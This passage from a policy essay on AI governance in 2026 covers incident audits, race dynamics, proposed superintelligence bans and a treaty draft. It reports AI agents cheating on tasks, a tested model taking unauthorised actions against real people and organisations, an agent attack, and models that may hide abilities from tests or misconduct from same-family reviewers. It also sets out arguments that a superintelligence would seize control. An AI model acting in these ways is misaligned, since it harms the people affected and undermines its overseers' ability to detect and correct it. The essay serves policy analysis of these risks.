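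The company then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer reading, which found the four known incidents and no others as serious. The scale of the search is reassuring, since no human team could read so much. But Claude, Anthropic's own AI, did the closer reading. If a future model learned to hide its misconduct, a reviewer from the same family might also miss it, and the second check would then add little to the first. Preparing for METR exposed the gap, which shows that outsiders can contribute even before they reach any conclusion.

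Government testers have also had accidents. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with its usual safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately allowed. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. A law requiring more testing would therefore also need rules on where and how to test, especially once a model is capable enough for a single escape to be disastrous.

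Comparisons between companies are rarer than assessments of one. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
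| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The low figures at the top show that developers can make this kind of misconduct uncommon. But its absence from one model is weak evidence about another, even from the same company, since the figures for Google's two models differ by a factor of nearly eight. An auditor who approved Google's procedures as a whole would miss that difference, so each model needs its own test.

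Even a 0.8 per cent rate of cheating may be too high for an agent that works unsupervised. If the rate were the same in ordinary use and each task were independent, an agent would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. The results do not measure the risk of catastrophe, because most cheating is harmless and a model that cheated in none of the 25 scenarios might still do something terrible in a situation nobody thought to test. OpenAI's agents carried out an attack earlier in the year despite the company's low score, although an older system may have been responsible.

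Drawing on the year's incidents, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems doing (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Many of those facts now come from AI companies. A legal duty to report incidents would help if companies find them.

### Companies that set their own limits

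Critics of control often say that companies have too much influence over the rules. Anthropic, for example, announced updated thresholds in its August report for the automation of AI research and for help with new biological and chemical weapons. A limit does little to constrain a company that can change it as its models approach it, though a company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, since early ones were guesses about models nobody had seen.

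The Accord also lets the company choose its auditor, which has been a problem in other industries. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat ordinarily chose and paid their own pollution auditors, many of whom falsely reported that emissions were within the limit. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of their measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they visited polluted less.

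A government could copy most of this for AI. The rechecking would be harder to copy, because an assessment of misalignment, unlike a pollution reading, often has no right answer. Few people have the skill to audit a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to. This shortage is the best argument for giving companies a large part in writing the rules for now, since officials who knew less might require the wrong tests. But it doesn't justify letting companies pick their auditors or veto what the auditors publish.

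### Whether safeguards make room for riskier systems

Partial safeguards may also encourage companies to build systems they would otherwise consider too dangerous. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, which cancelled out the lives saved. Later research found that seat belts save lives on balance, so less careful driving offsets at most part of their benefit.

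Safeguards could encourage more risk-taking with AI than with other technologies, because AI companies treat safety as a condition for moving on to the next model. Suppose that a model carries a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe and safeguards halve it. People are safer if the company still builds only one model. But if the safeguards lead it to build three, the total risk is 5.9 per cent, higher than the 4 per cent from building one without safeguards.

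Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about the race to the top. He thinks Anthropic is running two races at once, one towards safer practice and one towards superintelligence, and that it draws its rivals into both. He doesn't think the gains in safety justify the race to superintelligence, since he considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

Defenders of control can answer that the choice is seldom between a safeguarded model and no model. If Anthropic dropped its safeguards, OpenAI, Google and others would keep building models, and those models would still need testing. This argument is convincing for measures such as audits and incident reports, which would be useful under any policy, including a ban, since a government would need them for enforcement. It is weaker when a safeguard becomes the official reason for allowing a more dangerous system.

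Amodei's preferred form of pacing faces the same difficulty. It makes companies wait until their safeguards match their next model, so how long they wait depends on how strictly someone judges those safeguards. A lenient judge would let training resume almost at once. His promise that Anthropic would stop if it lost confidence that it could build AI safely also depends on the company recognising the danger, and METR doubted that the company's present methods would detect it.

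## How a prohibition on superintelligence would work

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that any AI company would recognise the danger in time. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that Yudkowsky cofounded. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. They want governments to ban superintelligence everywhere, because one reckless developer would be enough to cause this.

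### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction

Their argument has four premises:

1. Training does not reliably give an AI the aims its developers intend.
2. A superintelligence with different aims would have reason to take control from humans, and would be able to.
3. Nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.
4. Companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone solves these problems.

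The first premise comes from how developers make modern AI. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well on its training tasks. Developers do not write the model's aims themselves, and nobody can read those aims from the numbers. Models with different aims can behave equally well in training and very differently later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweet food because it was nourishing, but humans later invented sweeteners with no calories.

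Critics reply that developers have far more control than evolution had. They can choose the examples, test the result and train the model again, and their best models now rarely misbehave in tests. But good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about a model's aims if the model can recognise the test. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) add in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers have not solved easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still lie to users despite their developers' efforts.

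On the second premise, a superintelligence might kill people deliberately, to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of using the Earth's resources for something else. Some critics reply that an AI that cared even slightly about people would spare them, because the Earth is a tiny share of the resources it could reach in space. Yudkowsky and Soares think a slight concern for humans would probably be as distorted as any other aim.

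The third premise is the most important for policy, because engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and repairing it. Critics expect the same of AI, with weak systems failing first and developers learning from those failures what to fix. The attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026 fits this pattern, since it did little damage and persuaded Amodei to slow down. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that safety methods tested on systems too weak to take over are still untested on a system that could, and that they must work the first time. They compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach after launch.

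This answer is stronger if developers advance in small steps, because lessons from one model should then mostly carry over to the next. But if AI improves itself quickly, the first system able to take over may be very unlike anything people have studied.

Many companies hope to get around the fourth premise by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this could work but call it an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly and stronger ones are more dangerous to rely on. Amodei rejects the premise more directly, because he thinks careful developers can make AI safe.

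The case for a ban does not require Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. Someone who accepts the fourth premise and gives each of the others a 50 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, gets a 12.5 per cent risk of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues consider even 10 per cent unacceptable. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom reverses the book's title, saying one could equally claim that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. His reply applies to people alive today, but not to the generations that extinction would prevent from existing.

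### Three designs for a ban

The best-known demand for prohibition is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which Moore and Russell signed. Tens of thousands of people had signed it by the end of that year. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

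Scher and colleagues, who work on technical governance at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, drafted a treaty to show what a prohibition on superintelligence might involve. The Sanders–Casar bill would put a ban into American law.

| | Statement on Superintelligence | Draft agreement | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Public call | Treaty led by the United States and China | US federal law |
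| What it would stop | Development of superintelligence | Superintelligence, large training runs and research that leads towards it | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced AI temporarily |
| Who would decide what is allowed | Not specified | An international technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Penalties | None | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force as a last resort | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
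| How it would end | Scientific consensus and public support | Agreement between the United States and China that the danger has passed | The ban would not end. The pause would end once the department had staff and rules. |

The Statement's two conditions are easy to support partly because nobody has to apply them. Experts disagree widely about the danger, and the Statement does not specify who counts as an expert or how many would have to agree. A government could therefore justify either lifting or keeping the ban by choosing which experts to cite. Showing that people can control a superintelligence may also require building one.

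The bill avoids that problem by making its ban permanent and pausing systems that regulators might later approve. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would cover systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. It would begin immediately and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

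The length of the pause would depend on Congress, although its sponsors call it temporary. Opponents who could not repeal the law could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department, and so could supporters who wanted a longer pause.

Casar says the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Stan describes the last as a warning sign for officials to watch for, which would be much milder than a ban. Today's models already deceive people in some tests, so a ban on any system that can do so might cover most frontier models unless the department set a minimum level of deception.

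Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September 2026, before it had a number. An Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, wanted "a more measured approach", though it praised the sponsors. The bill had not become law by early December. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

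The bill would bind only people subject to American law, though it would also instruct the government to seek international agreements. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They therefore think only a worldwide ban would work.

Other campaigners want to stop more than superintelligence. In 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The moratorium would halt work on the most capable models, whether or not they were close to superintelligence.

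### What the draft agreement would forbid

Scher and colleagues' draft limits the two things that have made AI more capable, computing power and better algorithms. Its main rules apply to the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | The developer needs no permission. |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer reports the run in advance and uses only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree. |
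| Above 10²⁴ | The draft prohibits the run, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ | The draft prohibits the run. |

The limit is deliberately low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The draft would have prohibited both, but they fall below the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's limit. Anyone can download some of these, so no treaty could withdraw them. The draft lets people keep using them but limits how far anyone can improve them.

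Operations are easy to count, but they are a poor measure of danger because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a developer could match a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations with much less computing. The last column shows how long this would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored:

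| Years of progress | Operations needed | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

Within about four years, then, a developer could train the equivalent of a prohibited model without asking anyone for permission. A single invention can also produce about two years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

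The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Some restricted work would continue under government monitoring, while the rest would be illegal to fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

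If these restrictions slowed progress from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.3, the same hundredfold fall would take more than 17 years. Nobody knows whether the restrictions could slow progress that much.

### How governments would check

Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and place it under monitoring at a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

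Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a declared job to see whether the results matched. Training a model requires chips to exchange much more data than running one does, so slow cables between chips could prevent a company from training new models while still letting it serve its customers. If inspectors could not tell what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

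New chips would be fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. But China is building its own supply chain, which inspectors would also have to monitor.

Research is harder to monitor than chips, since much of it needs only a few people and ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues would have officials interview researchers, follow their job changes and place auditors in some organisations. Governments would also offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think governments could keep track of many of the researchers, because the leading AI companies had only about 5,000 technical staff in 2025, and a few hundred people may have been essential to the most advanced work.

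That estimate assumed that people do the research. Scher and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious that the AI models of August 2025 could bring superintelligence much closer just by running. Amodei now says AI does much of the work of building its successors. Thousands of copies of an existing model could work on better algorithms in a monitored data centre. An inspector who can distinguish only between training and running a model would take this for permitted use.

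The draft treaty would make the research illegal, but inspectors could detect it only by reading what the models were working on. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking how people use existing models would be much more intrusive and might become impossible as the models improve. A treaty signed in 2027 would therefore need stronger checks than those they designed in 2025.

### Who would enforce the ban, and how a country could leave

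An executive council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and each would have a veto. The council would oversee a technical body that set the detailed rules. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the computing limits or the boundaries of forbidden research for 30 days without waiting for the council.

If a government suspected a secret project, it could ask for an inspection, and the other country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council must be unanimous, so either superpower could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would at least look suspicious, and each government could still use spies and satellites. The draft also allows lighter checks at military and intelligence data centres, where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

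Enforcement would normally begin with trade sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, a country could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by force. The attacking country would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. Countries in the agreement would promise not to retaliate, but this would be hard to honour while under attack, and countries outside the agreement would not be bound by the promise. A strike on a nuclear-armed country's data centre could therefore start a war, which a safety agreement ought to prevent.

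Scher and colleagues explicitly included the use of force because they think a clear threat would make force less likely to be used. This depends on other governments believing the threat. A government that privately doubted the danger of superintelligence would be unlikely to risk a nuclear war to prevent it, and its rivals might guess this.

A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but only if it first handed over or disabled its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, the other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Leaving would therefore do little to free a country to develop frontier AI.

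### Banning something that does not yet exist

Legislators usually know what they are banning because it already exists. As far as anyone knows, no superintelligence exists yet, and there is no agreed test for one. Scher and colleagues define it as an AI capable of planning and successfully carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, because the test would be conclusive only if the system succeeded.

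Under the draft treaty, a developer that exceeds the computing limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. An inspector then needs to prove only how much computing the developer used. This makes the rule simple, but it would stop many harmless models and could miss a dangerous one trained by a more efficient method.

The definition in the Sanders–Casar bill relies more on what a system can do, and it has already changed. A summary Sanders and Casar released on 3 September covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its Astra model the same day and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. The ban might therefore have applied to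 a product already on the market.

According to Stan, the bill unveiled later that month covers only systems that beat humans in most domains or tasks, and systems that could destroy or disempower humanity. This definition is narrower, but a court would still need to know which humans to compare the system with. A model might beat the average person at most tasks but a specialist at only a few. The result also depends on how tasks are counted. If translating each pair of languages is a separate task, a good translation program beats almost everyone at thousands of tasks.

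A company could also stay within the law by training a model to be brilliant at research but poor at enough other things. The ban on precursor characteristics might catch such a model, since it covers particular dangers instead of general intelligence. But regulators can test only for dangers they have thought of, and a model that recognised their tests could hide its abilities.

Every test has gaps, so a workable law would probably use several. A computing limit can stop a project before it produces anything, while tests of ability could catch an efficient model that stayed under the limit. Superintelligence is hard to define, which is a good reason to set the threshold for the ban well below it, as the draft does. But that makes the ban much broader than its supporters often suggest, and a lower threshold deprives people of more of the AI that would be useful to them.

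### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. They arise at different stages:

| When the harm arises | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| People campaign for a pause | Nobody listens, no catastrophe follows, and the people who warned of one lose credibility. Governments notice how valuable AI is and compete harder. Some campaigners become violent, and the issue becomes too polarised for careful policy. AI companies close ranks and sideline safety researchers. |
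| Officials design the pause badly | It comes too early, so people refuse a later one that they need. Companies fill in forms instead of reducing risk. An exemption for national security moves the work into the military. |
| Developers evade the pause | Work moves underground or to less scrupulous countries. Governments cheat on a treaty, or come into conflict by accusing each other of cheating. |
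| The pause holds | A recession makes people more hostile to one another. The world waits longer for AI that could reduce other dangers. The enforcers acquire totalitarian power. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. A short pause hardens into a permanent ban. |

Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these is, and he notes that campaigns can also help by bringing more money to safety research. The 2023 letter is a partial test of his worry about credibility. Companies ignored it and no catastrophe followed, yet by 2026 the heads of several leading companies were themselves asking for slower development.

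Many of the objections on the list would also apply to pacing. Companies can treat audits as paperwork, and work can move abroad to escape a speed limit as well as a ban. Some of the remaining objections are more specific to prohibition, or more serious for it.

#### Underground development

Kurzweil warned in 2000 that bans would drive research underground. A hidden AI project would still need chips, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. At the speed assumed for the 16-chip cluster, 1,000 hidden chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, so a secret project could easily break the draft's limit. It would need more than three years to perform a hundred times as many.

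Chip monitoring could keep a secret project small, but a small project with much better algorithms might still be dangerous. Secrecy would also make it harder to recruit staff and get outside advice on safety. Bostrom's fear that the least scrupulous developers would take over development is reasonable, though they would have far less money and computing power than today's companies.

#### Power for the enforcers

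A government that can track chips and question scientists could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence might give one to ten people control of the most powerful technology in history. That argument is most persuasive to readers who expect alignment to succeed. Those who expect it to fail have less reason to fear a dictator with an obedient superintelligence, but even more reason to want a ban.

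The ban would require more surveillance if its limits on research failed. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, after two and a half years one chip could do what had taken 16. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong as well as difficult. They would rather monitor a few thousand researchers than everyone who owns a computer, but this would restrict scientists' freedom to publish in order to protect other people's privacy.

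#### Lost investment

Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and require the United States to give up its lead in AI. Companies could still sell access to existing models and develop specialised ones, so some AI investment would continue, but investors would no longer have a reason to fund ever larger training runs. Much of today's alignment research also depends on companies that hope to profit from more capable models, so a ban meant to gain time for that research would achieve little unless governments took over the funding.

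The researchers would also have to work with models no more capable than those that existed when the ban began. If Amodei is right that people can learn little about dangerous systems from much weaker ones, a ban could come too early to be useful. The models of 2026 are more useful to study than those of 2023 because they have already attacked computers without being instructed to.

#### A jump when the ban ends

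If chips and algorithms improved throughout a pause, developers could make years of progress almost at once when it ended. If algorithms alone improved threefold each year, the same computers would be 243 times as effective for training after five years. Society would also have had no chance to adjust to the intermediate models.

The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research and letting the council cap yearly production of AI chips. Governments could also end a ban gradually, for instance by raising the computing limit tenfold and waiting a year before raising it again. This would spread out the jump, but only if they kept enough control over the chips to enforce each new limit.

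#### A ban that never ends

Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last decades. They suggest lifting it when alignment researchers have years of proven success and broadly agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. A single, internationally monitored project could then proceed cautiously. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested genetically engineering exceptionally intelligent people to help humanity through the transition.

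But either the United States or China could veto any change and so keep the draft agreement in force indefinitely, even if the conditions had been met. A government might do this because it still feared superintelligence or because the existing balance of power suited it. The review conference, held every three years, could embarrass that government but could not overrule it.

Alternatively, the ban could expire after ten years unless both countries renew it. This would keep the ban from becoming permanent by accident, but it would let either government restart the race by refusing to renew.

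## Whether rival companies and states would keep to a slowdown

A government that let a ban lapse would probably argue that its rival was going to race anyway. Companies make the same argument against slowing down, and add that if they held back, someone less careful would take the lead.

Stopping makes the outcome worse only if a rival is close enough to take the lead and willing to carry on. The rival must also be less careful than the developer that stopped, or likely to put its victory to worse use, and its behaviour must not depend much on what the leader does. Suppose a careful leader would launch a system with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and its nearest rival would launch one with a 20 per cent risk. If the leader stops and the rival carries on as before, the risk doubles. But if the rival was skimping on safety only to catch up, and would cut its own risk to 8 per cent once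 nobody was ahead of it, the leader's restraint lowers the risk.

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that when a state races, its opponents become more likely to race too, so it may create the competition it fears. They also think that people overestimate what the winner would gain.

### A game between two states

Imagine that two states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. A state that races alone gains B if all goes well and loses C in a catastrophe, which has probability p. On average it gets

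(1 − p)B − pC.

If both states hold back, each gets zero. A state whose rival holds back should therefore do the same if p is greater than

B / (B + C).

If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good (B = 1, C = 9), the threshold is 10 per cent.

Above that threshold, neither state wants to race if the other holds back, but both may still race. A state that holds back loses if its rival succeeds, and it isn't protected from its rival's mistakes, because a superintelligence that escaped control would kill people in both countries.

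For example, suppose that racing alone carries a 15 per cent risk, and that the risk rises to 20 per cent if both race, because both hurry. Each then has an even chance of winning, and a rival's victory costs the loser 1. One state's average payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −2.2 |
| Race | −0.5 | −1.8 |

Both states do best if neither races, but a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. With these numbers, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to do the same.

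Verification reduces how much a state needs to trust its rival. If the state had an even chance of detecting a rival's race in time to join on equal terms, it would need only 29 per cent confidence that the rival would hold back. If it were certain to detect the race in time, it would lose nothing by holding back at first, however little it trusted the rival.

When the danger is smaller, trust is not enough to sustain an agreement. Suppose the risk is 5 per cent if one state races and 10 per cent if both do. Racing alone is then worth 0.5 and a mutual race −0.9. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how supporters of racing see AI, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Inspections could still sustain an agreement, because a state caught cheating ends up in a mutual race. In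 this example, cheating leaves a state worse off on average once inspectors catch more than about 36 per cent of cheats in time.

Both governments must also believe the danger is real. A state that puts the risk at 15 per cent has little reason to trust a rival that puts it at 1 per cent, since the rival would gain by being the only one to race.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed game to argue that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests. Its seven authors include Dung and Anthony Aguirre, the chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

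The players are two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each either races, accepting a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which removes the risk but slows it down. A safe win is worth 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs both states C. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

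where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). When σ is 0.1, this raises the chance of winning for one of two level rivals from 50 per cent to 82.

Let R be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too as long as

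C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × R − 1.

If the rival races, the state should still pause as long as

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × R − 1.

For level rivals in a winner-takes-all race, where W is 1 and σ is 0.1, these thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. The table shows what the formulas imply for C when one state has a lead:

| Stable outcome | Level rivals | Frontrunner has a 73% chance of winning | Frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning |
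|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 2.8 | C below 1.4 |
| Frontrunner pauses and laggard races | Never | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause if they trust each other, and otherwise both race | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C from 2.8 to 4.3 | Never |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 4.3 | C above 3.6 |

A moderate lead makes it harder to start a moratorium, because the laggard has more to gain by racing ahead while the frontrunner pauses. But if the feared catastrophe is bad enough, the frontrunner will pause without having to trust anyone, and the laggard will then prefer to pause too. With a large lead, in some cases the frontrunner pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with human players, also found that those who fell behind developed AI less safely.

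A moratorium is easier to sustain if losing is less terrible. If the loser still gets 30 per cent of the prize, the thresholds for evenly matched rivals fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that cuts corners is less sure of winning.

On these figures, anyone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as winning is good should want their country to pause even if its rival races. But governments act on the danger they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, citing opinion polls, the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain and President Biden's executive order of the same year. The order is weak evidence of a lasting trend, since Trump revoked it in January 2025.

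The model also makes a moratorium look better than it would be. In the model, a state that pauses takes no risk and can still win, so "pausing" means developing superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety, which nobody knows how to do. A real moratorium would leave both states without superintelligence for as long as it lasted. The model also has no middle option, such as pacing. Roussel and colleagues suspect that careful development might be the rational choice in a narrow range of cases, and they expect adding more states would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

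### Why more rivals and more information can increase the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models races among larger numbers of competitors, with n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

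Teams also differ from charities in that they dislike losing. "Enmity", e, measures how much. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster is

1 − μ / (en),

or zero if μ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues derive separate formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When μ is 2, the formulas give these risks:

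| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. Information about capabilities adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks to catch up. If every team's capability is public, a leader with a narrow lead has to cut safety until its closest rival no longer thinks competing is worthwhile.

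However, adding teams can reduce the risk if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled. For example, with μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

The finding about information does not directly count against verification, because it concerns how capable each team is, whereas inspectors need to know whether a state is keeping its promise. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot make promises, so information can't help to enforce them. The researchers acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Under a treaty, inspectors should therefore, where possible, report whether a country has broken the rules without revealing how close it is to superintelligence.

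The two models also differ in how bad a disaster is. In the 2013 model, a team with the highest enmity is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's success. Roussel and colleagues allow a catastrophe to be far worse than defeat, which is the main reason they conclude that a moratorium is possible.

### Commercial pressure and competition law

American officials have usually welcomed more competitors in AI. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" that overtook one another every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Such rivalry benefits customers, but Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that it can also endanger people who never buy the product.

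Senior staff at several leading companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development in a July statement. Altman has denied that OpenAI is trapped in a race and says it has slowed down alone before. Yet ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models shortly after their leaders called for pacing in September. The companies may have finished those models earlier, so the releases do not prove bad faith, but they show that a general promise to slow down commits a company to very little.

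Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would mainly change who is ahead, and has said that it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In the two-state game, this matches a player who will hold back only if it can trust the other to do the same. However, companies that agree to hold back may be breaking the law.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the lawyer Felstead (2026) explains why American competition law could stop rival labs from agreeing to a pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main such law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement not to develop or sell products.

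Companies that agree to slow down may not be able to use safety as a defence under antitrust law. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because it contradicted the law's basic policy, which assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about an agreement to prevent a catastrophe that would harm people outside the market. But a company that wrongly relied on this could face years of litigation and have to pay triple damages.

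The legal risk depends on how companies organise a pause:

| Form of pause | Legal risk | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Small, because rivals may carry on |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who orders a pause when a model fails a test | Uncertain | Greater, if the main developers all sign |
| Companies promise one another to pause | High | Greatest, if they can verify it |

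Felstead points out that the features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for leaving, are also the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove an illegal agreement.

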